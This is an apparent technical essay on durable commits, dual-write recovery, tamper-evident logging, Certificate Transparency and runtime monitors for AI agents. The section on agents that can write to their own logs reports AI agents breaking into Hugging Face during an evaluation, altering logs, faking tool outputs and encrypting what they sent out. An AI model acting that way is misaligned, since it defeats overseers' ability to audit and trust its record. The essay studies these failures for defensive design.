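Even correct code can lose a decision if it confirms it too early. When a program writes to a file, the operating system usually keeps the data in memory and moves it to disk later. A power failure in between erases the data. Before confirming a decision, the program must therefore wait for a synchronisation call such as fsync, which returns only after the system reports that the data has reached the disk.

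In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) distinguishes three events: the acknowledgement to the caller, the write to the operating system's memory, and the synchronisation to disk. If the acknowledgement comes first, a crash immediately afterwards leaves no trace of a decision the caller believes is on record. If it comes between the write and the synchronisation, the record survives a program crash but not a power failure. Background queues and cryptographic proofs don't change this, because they can only work with data that still exists.

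Beshane, an independent researcher, built RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that checks a request to an AI system against a written policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt showing whether the record is durable. He measured the overhead of each option on an Apple M4 Pro with four threads and prompts of 2,048 bytes.

| What happens before the answer | Median delay | Requests per second |
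|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.94 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record in memory | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Data synchronised to disk | 16.0 milliseconds | 240 |
| Data and file details synchronised | 16.0 milliseconds | 244 |

Synchronisation makes the median delay about 113 times longer, at 16 milliseconds, but most of that is waiting time because the prototype synchronises one record at a time while other threads queue. The delay is about 4 milliseconds with one thread and 32 with eight, while throughput stays near 243 requests per second. Many databases reduce this wait by saving a group of records with one call. An extra 16 milliseconds hardly matters for a refund decision that takes a language model several seconds, but it would matter for a service that records thousands of decisions per second.

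The receipt's guarantee covers only a single machine, and it does not prove that the model ran or that the caller gave the right model name. An administrator who can replace the program, keys and logs together can defeat it, and so can someone who restores an older valid copy of the whole directory. Beshane tested only one simple policy. He discloses that an earlier version of the project claimed performance that the released code did not reproduce.

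### Databases that answered too early

Some widely used systems acknowledge data before synchronising it to disk. *NATS 2.12.1* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports fault-injection tests of JetStream, a component of the NATS message system that replicates data with Raft. NATS described every message it acknowledged as "successfully persisted", but by default it acknowledged messages immediately and synchronised them to disk only every two minutes. In one run, simulated power failures across the cluster erased 131,418 of 930,005 messages, or about 14%.

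Replication is meant to protect against such losses, because several servers rarely lose power together. Kingsbury showed that a single power failure can still erase a committed decision if another server is slow or unreachable. Suppose servers A, B and C replicate the refund for order 42, with A as the leader. B confirms receiving the refund, but C has not received it yet. A treats the refund as committed because two of the three servers hold it in memory. B then loses power and restarts without the refund. If A now loses its connection, B and C form a majority without the refund.

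Raft's safety proof fails here because it assumes that a server that stored the entry still had it when voting for the next leader, but B had lost the entry by the time it voted. In Kingsbury's test, one simulated power failure combined with paused processes caused the loss of several seconds of acknowledged messages. The servers also held different sets of messages, even after they had all restarted and the network had recovered.

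Synadia, the company behind NATS, replied that one setting doesn't suit every user and that operators can choose how often to synchronise. The NATS documentation now describes the risk. According to it, synchronising after every message lowers throughput to a few hundred messages per second, close to Beshane's result on different software.

Kingsbury (2026), in *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, found a similar loss in a replicated database whose documentation recommended not flushing each commit to disk. When all three servers crashed at about the same time, the cluster regularly lost committed transactions. Before one crash, a row held a list ending in 51, 53, 56, 57, 58, 71. Afterwards, 158 and 159 followed 51 in place of the last five values, all of which the database had acknowledged.

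Turning on flushing made the loss much rarer but did not end it. One run with both process crashes and network failures lost about nineteen seconds of writes across four rows. Such losses occurred only once every few hours of testing, and Kingsbury considers them unlikely to affect production users. The MariaDB bug tracker listed the problem as critical and unresolved.

### When storage fails or misreports

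Synchronising before answering helps only if the program responds correctly to errors. After a restart, Verdi's server tried to open its snapshot and, if that failed, continued as if no snapshot existed. But a temporary shortage of memory or too many open files could also prevent it from opening a snapshot that did exist. In a test by Fonseca and colleagues, the server then answered clients as if nothing had happened before the crash. The old snapshot was still on disk, but the server could later overwrite it and make the loss permanent.

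A crash can also interrupt a write and leave an incomplete record at the end of the log. Verdi's server crashed every time it tried to read such a log, so an administrator had to repair the file by hand. Beshane's prototype discards an incomplete final record and continues, which is safe if the system never acknowledged that record. The prototype does not start if a complete record is corrupt or a sequence number is missing, since either may mean that an acknowledged decision has changed or disappeared.

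If the synchronisation call reports an error, the contents of the disk are uncertain. Repeating the call may not help, because some file systems mark the unsaved data as saved after the first failure, so a second call succeeds without writing it. Beshane's prototype stops accepting decisions after any failed write or synchronisation. The shop then cannot approve refunds until someone intervenes, but it doesn't issue receipts for records that may not exist.

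False reports of success are harder to handle. A disk may report that data is safe while the data is still in the disk's own temporary memory, and software that relies on the report cannot detect the error. Beshane's guarantee is therefore conditional on the operating system, file system, controller and device all behaving as documented.

Stored data can also change later. When Kingsbury flipped single bits or cut files short on a minority of NATS servers, one run lost 679,153 of 1,367,069 acknowledged messages. In another run, even a server with intact files lost most of its messages. A server with a corrupted snapshot file became leader, classified the message stream as abandoned and deleted its own copy. NATS had checksums meant to catch such damage. The usual safety proof for Raft doesn't cover corrupted storage, because it assumes that a server reads back what it wrote.

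### Recovering a payment that two systems record

Even if a shop's database never loses a commit, a separate company, the payment provider, still has to pay the refund. The two keep separate records, and no single transaction covers both. Engineers call this a dual write. In a common design, the shop saves the approved refund and a request to pay it in one database transaction. A separate program, the relay, sends each saved request to the provider and then stores a checkpoint that marks its progress.

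*Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log* (Andreakis, 2026) proves what such a relay can and cannot recover after a crash. Suppose that in one run the relay crashes just before it sends the refund for order 42, and in a second run it crashes after the provider accepts the refund but before the relay stores the checkpoint. The shop's log, outgoing requests and checkpoint are identical in both runs, so any recovery rule that reads only these must act the same way in both. Resending the refund would pay the customer twice in the second run, while not resending it would leave the customer unpaid in the first.

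Li's result about retries concerned an agent whose request might still be in transit. Andreakis's theorem holds even if every message arrives instantly, because the crash occurs between two steps that do not share a commit. The theorem's proof, checked in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, covers every recovery rule that uses only the sender's data, so a better checkpoint format cannot help.

The provider has the missing information. If its record of accepted requests is complete and current, the relay can compare that record with the shop's log and send only the requests that the record lacks. This works only if each request has a distinct position in the log and the provider's record starts with no duplicates or unauthorised payments.

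Even a correct record can go out of date before the relay acts on it. A request from before the crash may still be in a network queue. The relay finds no refund in the provider's record and sends one, and then the old request arrives as well. Andreakis's remedy is a fence. Each run of the relay gets a higher number than the last, and after a recovery the receiver rejects requests with older numbers. The receiver must accept the missing requests and raise the fence in one indivisible step. The fence may also reject a delayed request for a different refund, which the shop must then send again.

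Two recovery programs can also cause a duplicate refund, even when no message is delayed. If a supervisor wrongly concludes that the first program has died and starts a second, both may find the refund missing and send it. To prevent this, a program must claim the recovery and read the provider's record in one step, and the receiver must check that the claim is still current when the payment request arrives. If a program invalidates the other's claim only after finishing its own work, the other's payment can go through in the meantime.

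Many payment services offer idempotency keys instead of fences. The shop should create the key once, when it commits the decision, and derive it from the decision's position in the log. If each attempt had a new key, the provider could treat a retry as a new request and issue the refund twice. A key based on the contents would be the same for two legitimate refunds of 20 euros on the same order, so the provider would ignore the second.

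Keys also expire. Stripe may delete them after 24 hours, and Kafka, a widely used message system, discards its equivalent after one day by default, with some exceptions. If the shop's relay fails on Friday evening and resends its last request on Monday, the provider may treat the request as new. Stripe's cap on total refunds would stop a second full refund, but a partial refund of 50 euros could go out twice. After a long outage, the relay therefore has to check the provider's payment records before it resends anything.

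A skipped payment can go unnoticed, whereas customers may report a double payment. If the checkpoint moves past a request that the relay never sent, the database is still consistent, so auditing it reveals no error. Jepsen found a comparable fault in Orkes Conductor, a platform that coordinates multi-step tasks. Conductor could mark an acknowledged workflow as completed even though the workflow had never run. Orkes fixed this in version 5.5.6.

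Andreakis's theorems cover one sender and one receiver, and he did not verify any real payment service or relay. His model treats a fenced recovery as a single step, so it does not describe a crash during recovery. When he published the work, no independent expert had reviewed the formal definitions.

Recovery is hardest when the shop's own log has lost entries, as in Kingsbury's tests. Andreakis constructed two cases with identical surviving data and the same number of lost entries, but a payment was due in only one of them. If the shop decides from this data alone, it will get one case wrong, either paying a refund that nobody approved or leaving a customer unpaid. To avoid both errors, the shop needs the contents of the lost entries from another copy.

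## How can later tampering with the record be detected?

Most of the losses described so far came from crashes and bugs. Someone who changes an entry on purpose can also hide the change by editing every copy and backup. Cryptography cannot prevent this, but it lets a person who stored a short value beforehand detect the change.

### Committing to a single decision

A commitment scheme lets someone fix a value now and reveal it later. To commit to a log line m, the shop picks a random number r, called a salt, and publishes

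c = H(r || m)

where H is a hash function and || joins two strings. To open the commitment, the shop reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute c.

The scheme must be binding, meaning the shop cannot open c to a different line. If salts have a fixed length, opening c to "refund 24 euros" would require finding a second input with the same hash, which is infeasible. The scheme must also be hiding, meaning c reveals nothing useful about m before the shop opens it.

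An unsalted hash binds the shop to a record but often fails to hide its contents. Suppose the shop publishes the hash of "order 42, refund 240.00". A competitor who knows the format can hash all 100,000 amounts below 1,000 euros in under a second and find the match. Reversing a hash is hard only if the input is hard to guess, which a secret 32-byte salt ensures. If the shop later destroys the salt, nobody can test guesses against the published hash, which can matter when the law requires erasure.

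### Linking entries in a chain

A hash chain commits to a whole sequence of entries. Starting from a fixed value h_0, the shop computes for each entry e_i

h_i = H(h_{i-1} || e_i)

Suppose order 42 is the third of eight entries. If someone changes 240 to 24, h_3 and every later value change, up to h_8, the head of the chain. A tax inspector who wrote down h_8 last month will get a different result when recomputing the chain.

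If the inspector wrote nothing down, the chain gives no protection against the shop. The shop can change the entry, recompute every later hash and present a consistent chain. Recomputing the hashes for a million short entries takes about a second on an ordinary computer.

Chains also make it inconvenient to prove that a single entry is in the log. To show that order 42 belongs to the chain with head h_8, the shop has to supply h_2, the entry itself and all five later entries. In a log of a million entries, the proof could contain most of the log, including other customers' refunds.

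### Proving one entry among a million

A Merkle tree makes this proof much shorter. For eight entries, the shop first hashes each one, which gives a1 to a8, and then hashes the results in pairs:

- b1 = H(a1 || a2), b2 = H(a3 || a4), b3 = H(a5 || a6), b4 = H(a7 || a8)
- c1 = H(b1 || b2), c2 = H(b3 || b4)
- root = H(c1 || c2)

To prove that order 42 is the third entry, the shop supplies the hashes a4, b1 and c2. The inspector hashes the entry to get a3, combines a3 with a4 to get b2, combines b1 with b2 to get c1, and combines c1 with c2. If the result equals the root the inspector already has, the entry is in the tree. If the shop had changed 240 to 24 in the entry, it could pass this test only by finding two different inputs with the same hash.

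Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a tree with 2^20 entries (about a million), the proof contains 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The proof does not reveal any other entry.

Practical designs add one prefix to entries and another to pairs of hashes before hashing them. Otherwise the shop could present the string a3 || a4 as an entry, because its hash also appears in the tree.

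### Proving that the log only grew

The inspector also needs to know that today's log contains every entry from last month's log. Suppose the log had six entries then and has eight now. The old root was H(c1 || b3), because no entries followed the sixth. The new root is H(c1 || H(b3 || b4)).

The shop supplies c1, b3 and b4, which together are called a consistency proof. The inspector computes the old root from c1 and b3, then the new root from all three. If both results match, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because the same c1 and b3 went into both roots. If the shop had changed order 42 in the meantime, c1 would be different, and the shop could not feasibly find hashes that produce both roots. Like the proof for a single entry, a consistency proof for a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

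Operators usually publish the root as a signed tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries, the time and the operator's signature. If the shop signs two heads for eight entries with different roots, anyone with its public key can verify that it has produced two histories. Heads for different numbers of entries are weaker evidence, because although the shop should be able to supply a consistency proof for them, it may fail to do so because of a fault rather than fraud.

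### Keys that cannot rewrite the past

An intruder who takes over the shop's server can take its signing key and sign a false history. Forward-secure logging limits the damage by replacing the key after every entry and destroying the old one. The intruder can compute later keys from the current one, but not the keys that protected earlier entries.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in Nitro, a system that records the requests programs make to the Linux kernel. It considers an intruder whose break-in is logged shortly before the intruder gains full control. Many logging systems queue entries before processing them, which gives the intruder time to change them. Nitro processes each entry immediately, inside the kernel.

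Nitro uses message authentication codes, which are like signatures except that the same secret key creates and checks them. It computes a code for each new entry and combines it with a running tag that covers all earlier entries. Then it derives a new key from its secret state and overwrites the old values. The auditor, who has the initial secret, can recompute every key and check the final tag.

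Simply storing these tags next to the entries would allow a truncation attack. An intruder could delete the latest entries, find the old tag that matches the shortened log and present it as the current one. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier system called KennyLoggings has this weakness. Nitro instead saves its tag only occasionally and encrypts it with a value that it then overwrites. The saved tags also help the auditor see how much of a damaged log is intact.

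Logging systems can lose entries when the computer is busy, even without an attack. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of log data lost in seven stress tests, averaged over 30 runs. QuickLog2 is an earlier tamper-evident system, and eAudit is a fast logger without cryptographic protection.

| System | Simulated mail server | Kernel compilation | Worst of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | 93.92% | 30.92% | 98.03% |
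| eAudit | 1.94% | 0.00% | 4.94% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography | 35.67% | 9.75% | 52.11% |
| Nitro | 0.37% | 0.00% | 2.17% |

If the system itself drops an entry after including it in the tag, the final tag no longer matches, just as if an intruder had deleted the entry.

QuickLog2 increased the processor time of the programs it monitored by 15.9% to 895.1%. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times better with everyday software such as Firefox. Adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit raised eAudit's overhead about 5.8 times, so most of the gain comes from redesigning the logger around the cryptography. For example, Nitro keeps a separate key for each processor core so that the cores do not have to wait for one another.

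A variant called Nitro-R discards repeated entries before protecting the rest. This lowers the overhead by a further 34% on average according to the study's introduction, but by 24% for the stress tests and 11% for everyday software according to its detailed results. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original version for financial systems, where a repeated entry may matter.

Nitro protects against an intruder, but not against an operator who kept a copy of the initial secret, since that person can compute every key and forge a new log. It also cannot stop an intruder from wiping the disk. The auditor would notice that entries are missing but could not recover them.

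### When the operator shows two histories

In a split-view attack, a dishonest operator shows different logs to different people instead of changing a log that someone has already seen. For example, the shop could keep one log for the customer, where order 42 has a refund of 240 euros, and another for the tax inspector, where the refund is 2,400 euros. Both logs are append-only and have valid signatures. The customer and the inspector each receive correct proofs, so neither notices the discrepancy unless they compare tree heads.

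A witness can compare tree heads for the customer and the inspector. It stores the latest tree head it has seen and co-signs a new one only if the shop supplies a valid consistency proof, which the witness can check without reading any entries. Suppose the witness has co-signed the customer's version of the log, which has eight entries. When the shop asks it to co-sign the inspector's version, the proof fails, so the witness refuses. If the customer and the inspector accept only co-signed heads, the shop can no longer show them different histories.

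The witness could collude with the shop, so a cautious design uses several. As with quorums of servers, the protection depends on how much the groups that sign overlap. If three of five witnesses must sign, two conflicting heads may share only one witness, so one dishonest witness could be enough to create a split view. If four must sign, the two heads share at least three witnesses, all of whom would have to be dishonest. However, the shop then cannot get a new head co-signed when two of the five are offline.

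### Missing entries and false entries

A valid hash chain does not show that the log is complete. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package by Brian Kuan that records an AI agent's actions, including tool calls and approvals, in a hash chain. The project's page, *halo record*, warns that an operator can delete a bad day's records and rebuild the chain, or never write a record at all. The project's remedy is an outside witness that regularly stores the number of records and the hash at the head of the chain.

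This remedy is only partial. If the witness stored the count at noon, the operator can no longer remove a record written before noon without detection, but can still remove one from 12:10 undetected before the next visit. The witness also cannot detect a refund that the agent paid but never recorded, because the count never included it. The project's page nevertheless calls the result of this check a "completeness verdict". Kuan plans to finance the project by selling a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in how much people expect from one.

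In *PerceptFence*, Negi and Beshane (2026) acknowledge a similar gap in their prototype, which removes sensitive content from a shared screen before an AI assistant sees it. The prototype keeps its audit log in memory as a hash chain. Checking the chain detects edited or reordered entries, but an empty log or one with its last entries cut off still passes. Any hash chain checked on its own has this weakness, because the first five entries of a valid chain of eight are themselves a valid chain. Numbering the entries reveals a gap in the middle but not missing entries at the end. They do not claim that their log is complete, and they leave durable evidence to a separate project, RuntimeGuard-AI.

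Hashing also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the log records that the customer returned the goods, a signature from a separate party, such as the warehouse, makes it harder for the shop to invent the return. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, Salfeld-Nebgen (2026) proposes such signatures for high-risk actions by AI agents, but notes that they show only that a source vouched for a fact. The source may be mistaken, or someone may have stolen its key.

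An auditor can detect omissions if someone else has an independent record of the same events. For example, the auditor can check the shop's log for every refund on the payment provider's list. A stricter method is to let an action take effect only if it has been recorded. If the provider paid only refunds that came with proof of inclusion in a co-signed log, the shop could not pay a refund through that provider without logging it.

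### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency has applied a version of the stricter method to the web for more than a decade. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular website, and browsers use it to check that they have reached the right site. Many organisations, called certificate authorities, can issue certificates for almost any site, so a single careless or compromised authority could help an impostor pose as a bank. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs built as Merkle trees. Site owners, or monitoring services working for them, search the logs for certificates that nobody requested.

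An authority can issue a public certificate without logging it, but major browsers reject any that doesn't come with signed receipts from recognised logs.

The logs have exposed serious mistakes. In 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec's Thawte brand had issued a pre-certificate for google.com without Google's permission. A pre-certificate is the version that goes into the logs before the final certificate. More recent cases include ordinary errors. In *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (December 2025), Andrew Ayer reported that he had detected 16 authorities issuing certificates that some or all mainstream browsers rejected. The authorities had mishandled the move to new sections of the logs or to a new log design. Visitors to the affected sites saw a security warning, so the rule also harms honest users.

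Software that does not check for receipts may still accept an unlogged certificate. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, announced that it would log all its public website certificates, including test certificates, from 1 June 2026. It cited Google Chrome's policy as the reason.

Individual logs have often failed. A list of failures from transparency.dev, a site about such logs, includes an inconsistent tree head after a botched recovery in 2017 and outages of several days or weeks in 2022, 2023 and 2025. In 2024, data corruption left a log with a receipt for a certificate it had not included. To outsiders, an inconsistent tree head from a bad recovery may look the same as an attempt to show two histories. The operator cannot correct it without anyone noticing, because other people already have the signed head.

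Some damaged logs therefore have to close. Chrome retired DigiCert's Yeti 2025 log after unrecoverable errors (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). Certificate authorities then have to use the remaining logs. Feisty Duck, which publishes a web security newsletter, reports that this has worked so far, but that five organisations operate the logs that hold most of the world's certificates.

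A log is little help to monitors if nobody can read it, even if its contents are correct. Le Bihan (2025) reported in *Frequent 502/503 errors from DigiCert Wyvern 2026h1 log* that he was getting so many errors that he was falling behind in reading new entries. Chrome's monitoring found that the errors had pushed the log below the required 99% availability in less than a day.

Monitoring also needs someone to act on the results. In mid-2025 Cloudflare's new Raio logs were missing some of the files that hold their data. After an outsider raised the issue, Valenta (2025) explained in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards* that Cloudflare's monitor had detected the fault but sent no alert. A bug in the recovery code had caused the missing files. After failing to write a file, the log tried to reload its last good state, and when that failed too, it continued in a bad state.

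The current design, called Static CT, removes one source of such failures. Under the original standard, a log could issue a receipt immediately and add the certificate later, usually within 24 hours. If the log lost the certificate in between, the receipt was for an entry that was never added, just as a database can lose a refund that it confirmed before saving it to disk. Let's Encrypt (2025), a non-profit certificate authority, explains that Static CT logs add each certificate to the tree before they return a receipt, which makes the reply slightly slower. The receipt contains the certificate's position in the tree, so a browser or monitor can find the data it needs to check inclusion.

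Static CT logs store the tree in numbered files called tiles, which do not change once complete. Transparency.dev argues that the logs do not need databases because they never have to update or delete an entry, and it lists several past failures that began with databases. Let's Encrypt now runs two static logs, Sycamore and Willow. In *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes*, McPherrin (2026) announced in January the shutdown of the 2025 sections of Let's Encrypt's older log, Oak.

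Let's Encrypt describes the position in the receipt as a step towards browsers verifying the Merkle proofs directly. Until they do, a browser that accepts a receipt trusts the log's signature, and detecting a false receipt depends on people checking the logs.

### Agents that can write to their own logs

An agent that can run code may be able to change its own record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents altered some logs they could reach and that more than 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained deliberately false tool outputs. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, saw no agent alter the source of the transcripts, and all the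 false outputs they saw were easily noticed tests.

Altered logs and false outputs need different defences. To prevent the agent from altering past entries, the operator can store the log on a separate machine where the agent has no write permission, and send tree heads to a witness. This does not help with a false output, because it is already wrong when it enters the log. For that, the recorder has to receive the result directly from the tool, not through anything the agent controls.

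By default, the halo-record package runs inside the agent's own program. An agent that can change that program could skip a record or supply a false one, and the chain would still be valid. The package can also import records from gateways, which sit between an agent and its tools. These records are better evidence if the agent cannot control the gateway.

### What Hugging Face could recover

Kuan cites the intrusion as a reason to adopt tamper-evident logs. He told Help Net Security that, according to Hugging Face's own write-up, the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, in late July, and Willison (2026) called it extremely detailed. A summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) supports Kuan's claim, stating that Hugging Face retrieved "some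 of the agent logs" and reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

The company's first announcement, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gave a different impression. It mentioned an analysis of the "full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. The two accounts are compatible if "full" meant everything the company had recovered by then. But 17,600 is a count of recovered actions, and neither account gives the total.

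The agent ran the attack from a server outside Hugging Face, on which it had gained administrator rights. Hugging Face retrieved the logs from that server while stopping the intrusion and compared them with records from its own platform. A hash chain stored only on that server would have been weak evidence, because an administrator can rebuild it. An outside witness with a recent count of the log entries could have shown how many were missing, but not what they contained.

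Kuan's claim is about what the victim could retrieve, but other records of the incident existed. OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators about 1,300 agent transcripts, most covering 7 to 13 July.

Some of the evidence Hugging Face did have was hard to read because the agent had split and encrypted much of what it sent. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the agent's key.

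## What can a runtime monitor guarantee before and after an action is executed?

A runtime monitor checks each action before the system executes it, whereas a tamper-evident log can prove to a tax inspector that a shop paid a forbidden refund only after the money has gone. The monitor's guarantees depend on what it can observe and what it can do besides stopping the agent.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a program

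Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has information about the run so far, but not about what the program will do later or might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties.

A runtime monitor checks one run at a time, so it can enforce only rules that each run satisfies or breaks by itself. It therefore can't enforce limits on information flow. Whether an agent's messages reveal a secret depends on what those messages would have been if the secret had been different, and the monitor has no access to that other run.

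The monitor also cannot allow a violation that later steps might repair, because the program might stop first. Once a run breaks the rule, every continuation of it must therefore break the rule too. Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets all these conditions is a safety property.

For order 42, a monitor can enforce "at most one refund" by counting payments and halting the agent before it makes a second. It cannot enforce "the customer eventually receives every approved refund", because halting the agent does not send a payment.

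A runtime monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation can be detected in finite time, but halting the program cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. The monitor must also see every relevant action, and the program must not be able to change the monitor, since otherwise an agent could, for example, reset the payment counter and pay twice.

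### Holding actions back

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a more capable monitor called an edit automaton, a state machine that can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can also delay an action by suppressing it now and inserting it later, while the program continues as if the action had succeeded.

Suppose the shop requires an entry in its books for every refund. The sequence "pay" breaks this rule unless "record" follows it. When the payment request arrives, a monitor that can only halt the agent must either stop a run that might have become valid or let the payment through and risk the agent crashing before recording it. An edit automaton holds the payment until the agent writes the entry, then releases both.

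Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged. They proved that edit automata can achieve both for infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The proof also requires that doing nothing be valid and that software can check whether any finite run is valid.

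The bookkeeping rule qualifies because the run becomes valid again after each matching entry, and the monitor can then release the actions it has held. A rule that the agent must eventually close every file it opens does not qualify, because the agent could always open a new file before closing the previous one, and some file would then always be open.

Delay works only if the program can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply before deciding whether to actually send it. Delay also fails in the refund example if the entry must contain the payment provider's confirmation number, because the provider issues that number only after it receives the request.

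Once a refund has passed its commit point, a monitor can still raise an alarm or start a compensating action, but it can no longer enforce a rule by blocking the payment. To prevent an effect, the monitor must decide before the commit point, using only the information available at that time.

### A verified backup for an untrusted controller

A moving car keeps moving after its software is halted. The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, adds a simpler, verified backup controller that can bring the system to safety. In a car, an untrusted controller, such as a neural network, normally drives, and a switching rule gives the backup control while there is still enough room to stop.

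Suppose the car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. The backup brakes at 5 m/s², and half a second passes before the brakes take effect. The car then needs

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop, so the backup must take over at least 50 metres from the obstacle. If the switching rule checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the threshold has to be 52 metres.

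The calculation also assumes that the car keeps a constant speed during the delay. If the untrusted controller can still accelerate at 2 m/s² for that half second, the car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. Braking then takes another 44.1 metres, for a total of about 54.4 metres. The switching rule therefore has to allow for the worst action the controller can take before the switch takes effect.

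The main advantage of Simplex is that this proof holds however the neural network chooses its actions. But it relies on the sensors, the switch and the assumed braking power. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 60 metres to stop. If the backup takes over 50 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at about 9 m/s.

### Shields for learned controllers

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The shield can remove unsafe options when the controller chooses from a short list, or replace an unsafe number, such as a steering angle, with a safe one. Training should then use the action the system executed, which may differ from the one the controller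 proposed.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this in a simulated grid where an agent can slip into lava. The software calculated the risk of every action in every state and blocked actions above a threshold (0.01 in one experiment, 0.001 in another). The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely touched the lava. An unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training, so a good reward did not show that an agent was safe.

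A shield can also prevent the learned controller from ever acting. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) tests its shield on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a simple feedback controller as the backup. The robot stayed safe and earned all 1,000 points available for remaining healthy, but the shield intervened at every step. The paper concludes that the method's usefulness depends on how good the backup is and how many states it can recover from.

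For this reason, a safety score should come with an intervention rate, the share of states in which the shield overrides the controller. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) treats a high rate as a sign that the shield and the controller are poorly matched. It also requires the shield's physical parameters to equal the environment's and rechecks them after each system change. A shield still using dry-road braking parameters on a wet road would fail this check.

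### What a software agent can fall back on

The obvious goal for a car's backup is to stop the car. For a software agent, the closest equivalent is usually to do nothing, for example by rejecting a payment request and asking an employee. This works well before the agent's actions have had any effect, but poorly in the middle of a task. If the monitor stops an agent after it has reserved a replacement item and booked a courier, the shop still has to deal with both.

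Garcia-Molina and Salem addressed this problem for databases in *Sagas* (1987). A long transaction can block other work for hours, so they split it into short transactions T1 to Tn that commit separately. Each one except the last has a compensation, written C1, C2 and so on. The system guarantees that it will execute one of two sequences:

- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1

In the second case, the task failed after step j and the system compensated for the completed steps in reverse order. The shop would cancel the courier and then release the replacement.

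A saga gives up isolation, since other people can see and act on the intermediate results. Another customer who found the replacement out of stock may have bought it elsewhere, and releasing the reservation doesn't recover that sale. The guarantee also assumes that every compensation eventually succeeds. Compensating a refund means charging the customer again, which the bank may decline. The shop should therefore issue the refund last, so that no later failure requires reversing it.

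### Holding a whole task until it passes

Cordon, the system by Chen and colleagues that stages an agent's changes, reduces the need for compensation by releasing outside effects only at the end of a task. Its commit condition is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C_t) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the task, and C_t contains the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy at time t. E stands for outside effects, W for local writes and D for local deletions. Cordon commits a task only if the task meets the current constraints, its outside effects are still pending and its local changes are still reversible.

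Checking a whole task can expose violations that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises it and posts the summary to a staff channel. All three steps are routine, but the summary may leak the key even without repeating it word for word. Cordon records which earlier results each new result came from, so it can trace the summary back to the key.

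In the test of 45 risky workflows, the imitations of existing defences failed to stop 31 violations, detecting 5 after the effect had happened and missing the other 26. Chen and colleagues built these imitations themselves, so the real products might do better.

In 15 recovery trials where agents had made unwanted changes to their files, Cordon undid the changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no differences, and allowed the task to resume every time. Resetting the files with Git, a common version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences. Adding Git's cleaning command removed those, but 3 of the 15 trials still failed because Git did not restore changed file permissions.

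Cordon's effect on task time depended on how often users approved risky tasks. Mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, when users approved everything, and fell to 23.6 seconds when they rejected everything, because rejected tasks ended early. Cordon did not reduce success on subsets of two standard benchmarks of harmless tasks.

If Cordon crashes while releasing external effects, it resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it marks the effect for audit or compensation.

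### Checking what an agent remembers

Even a well-staged refund can be wrong if it depends on a false note in the agent's memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, apply the idea of a commit to such notes. In their example, a support agent notes that order 841 qualifies for a refund. In most systems, other agents can act on the note immediately. MemTX marks it as tentative and requires it to pass four checks:

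- The agent's stated confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority is at least 0.9.
- The note applies at the current time.
- It does not conflict with a newer note or one from a more authoritative source.
- It does not depend on a note that someone is withdrawing.

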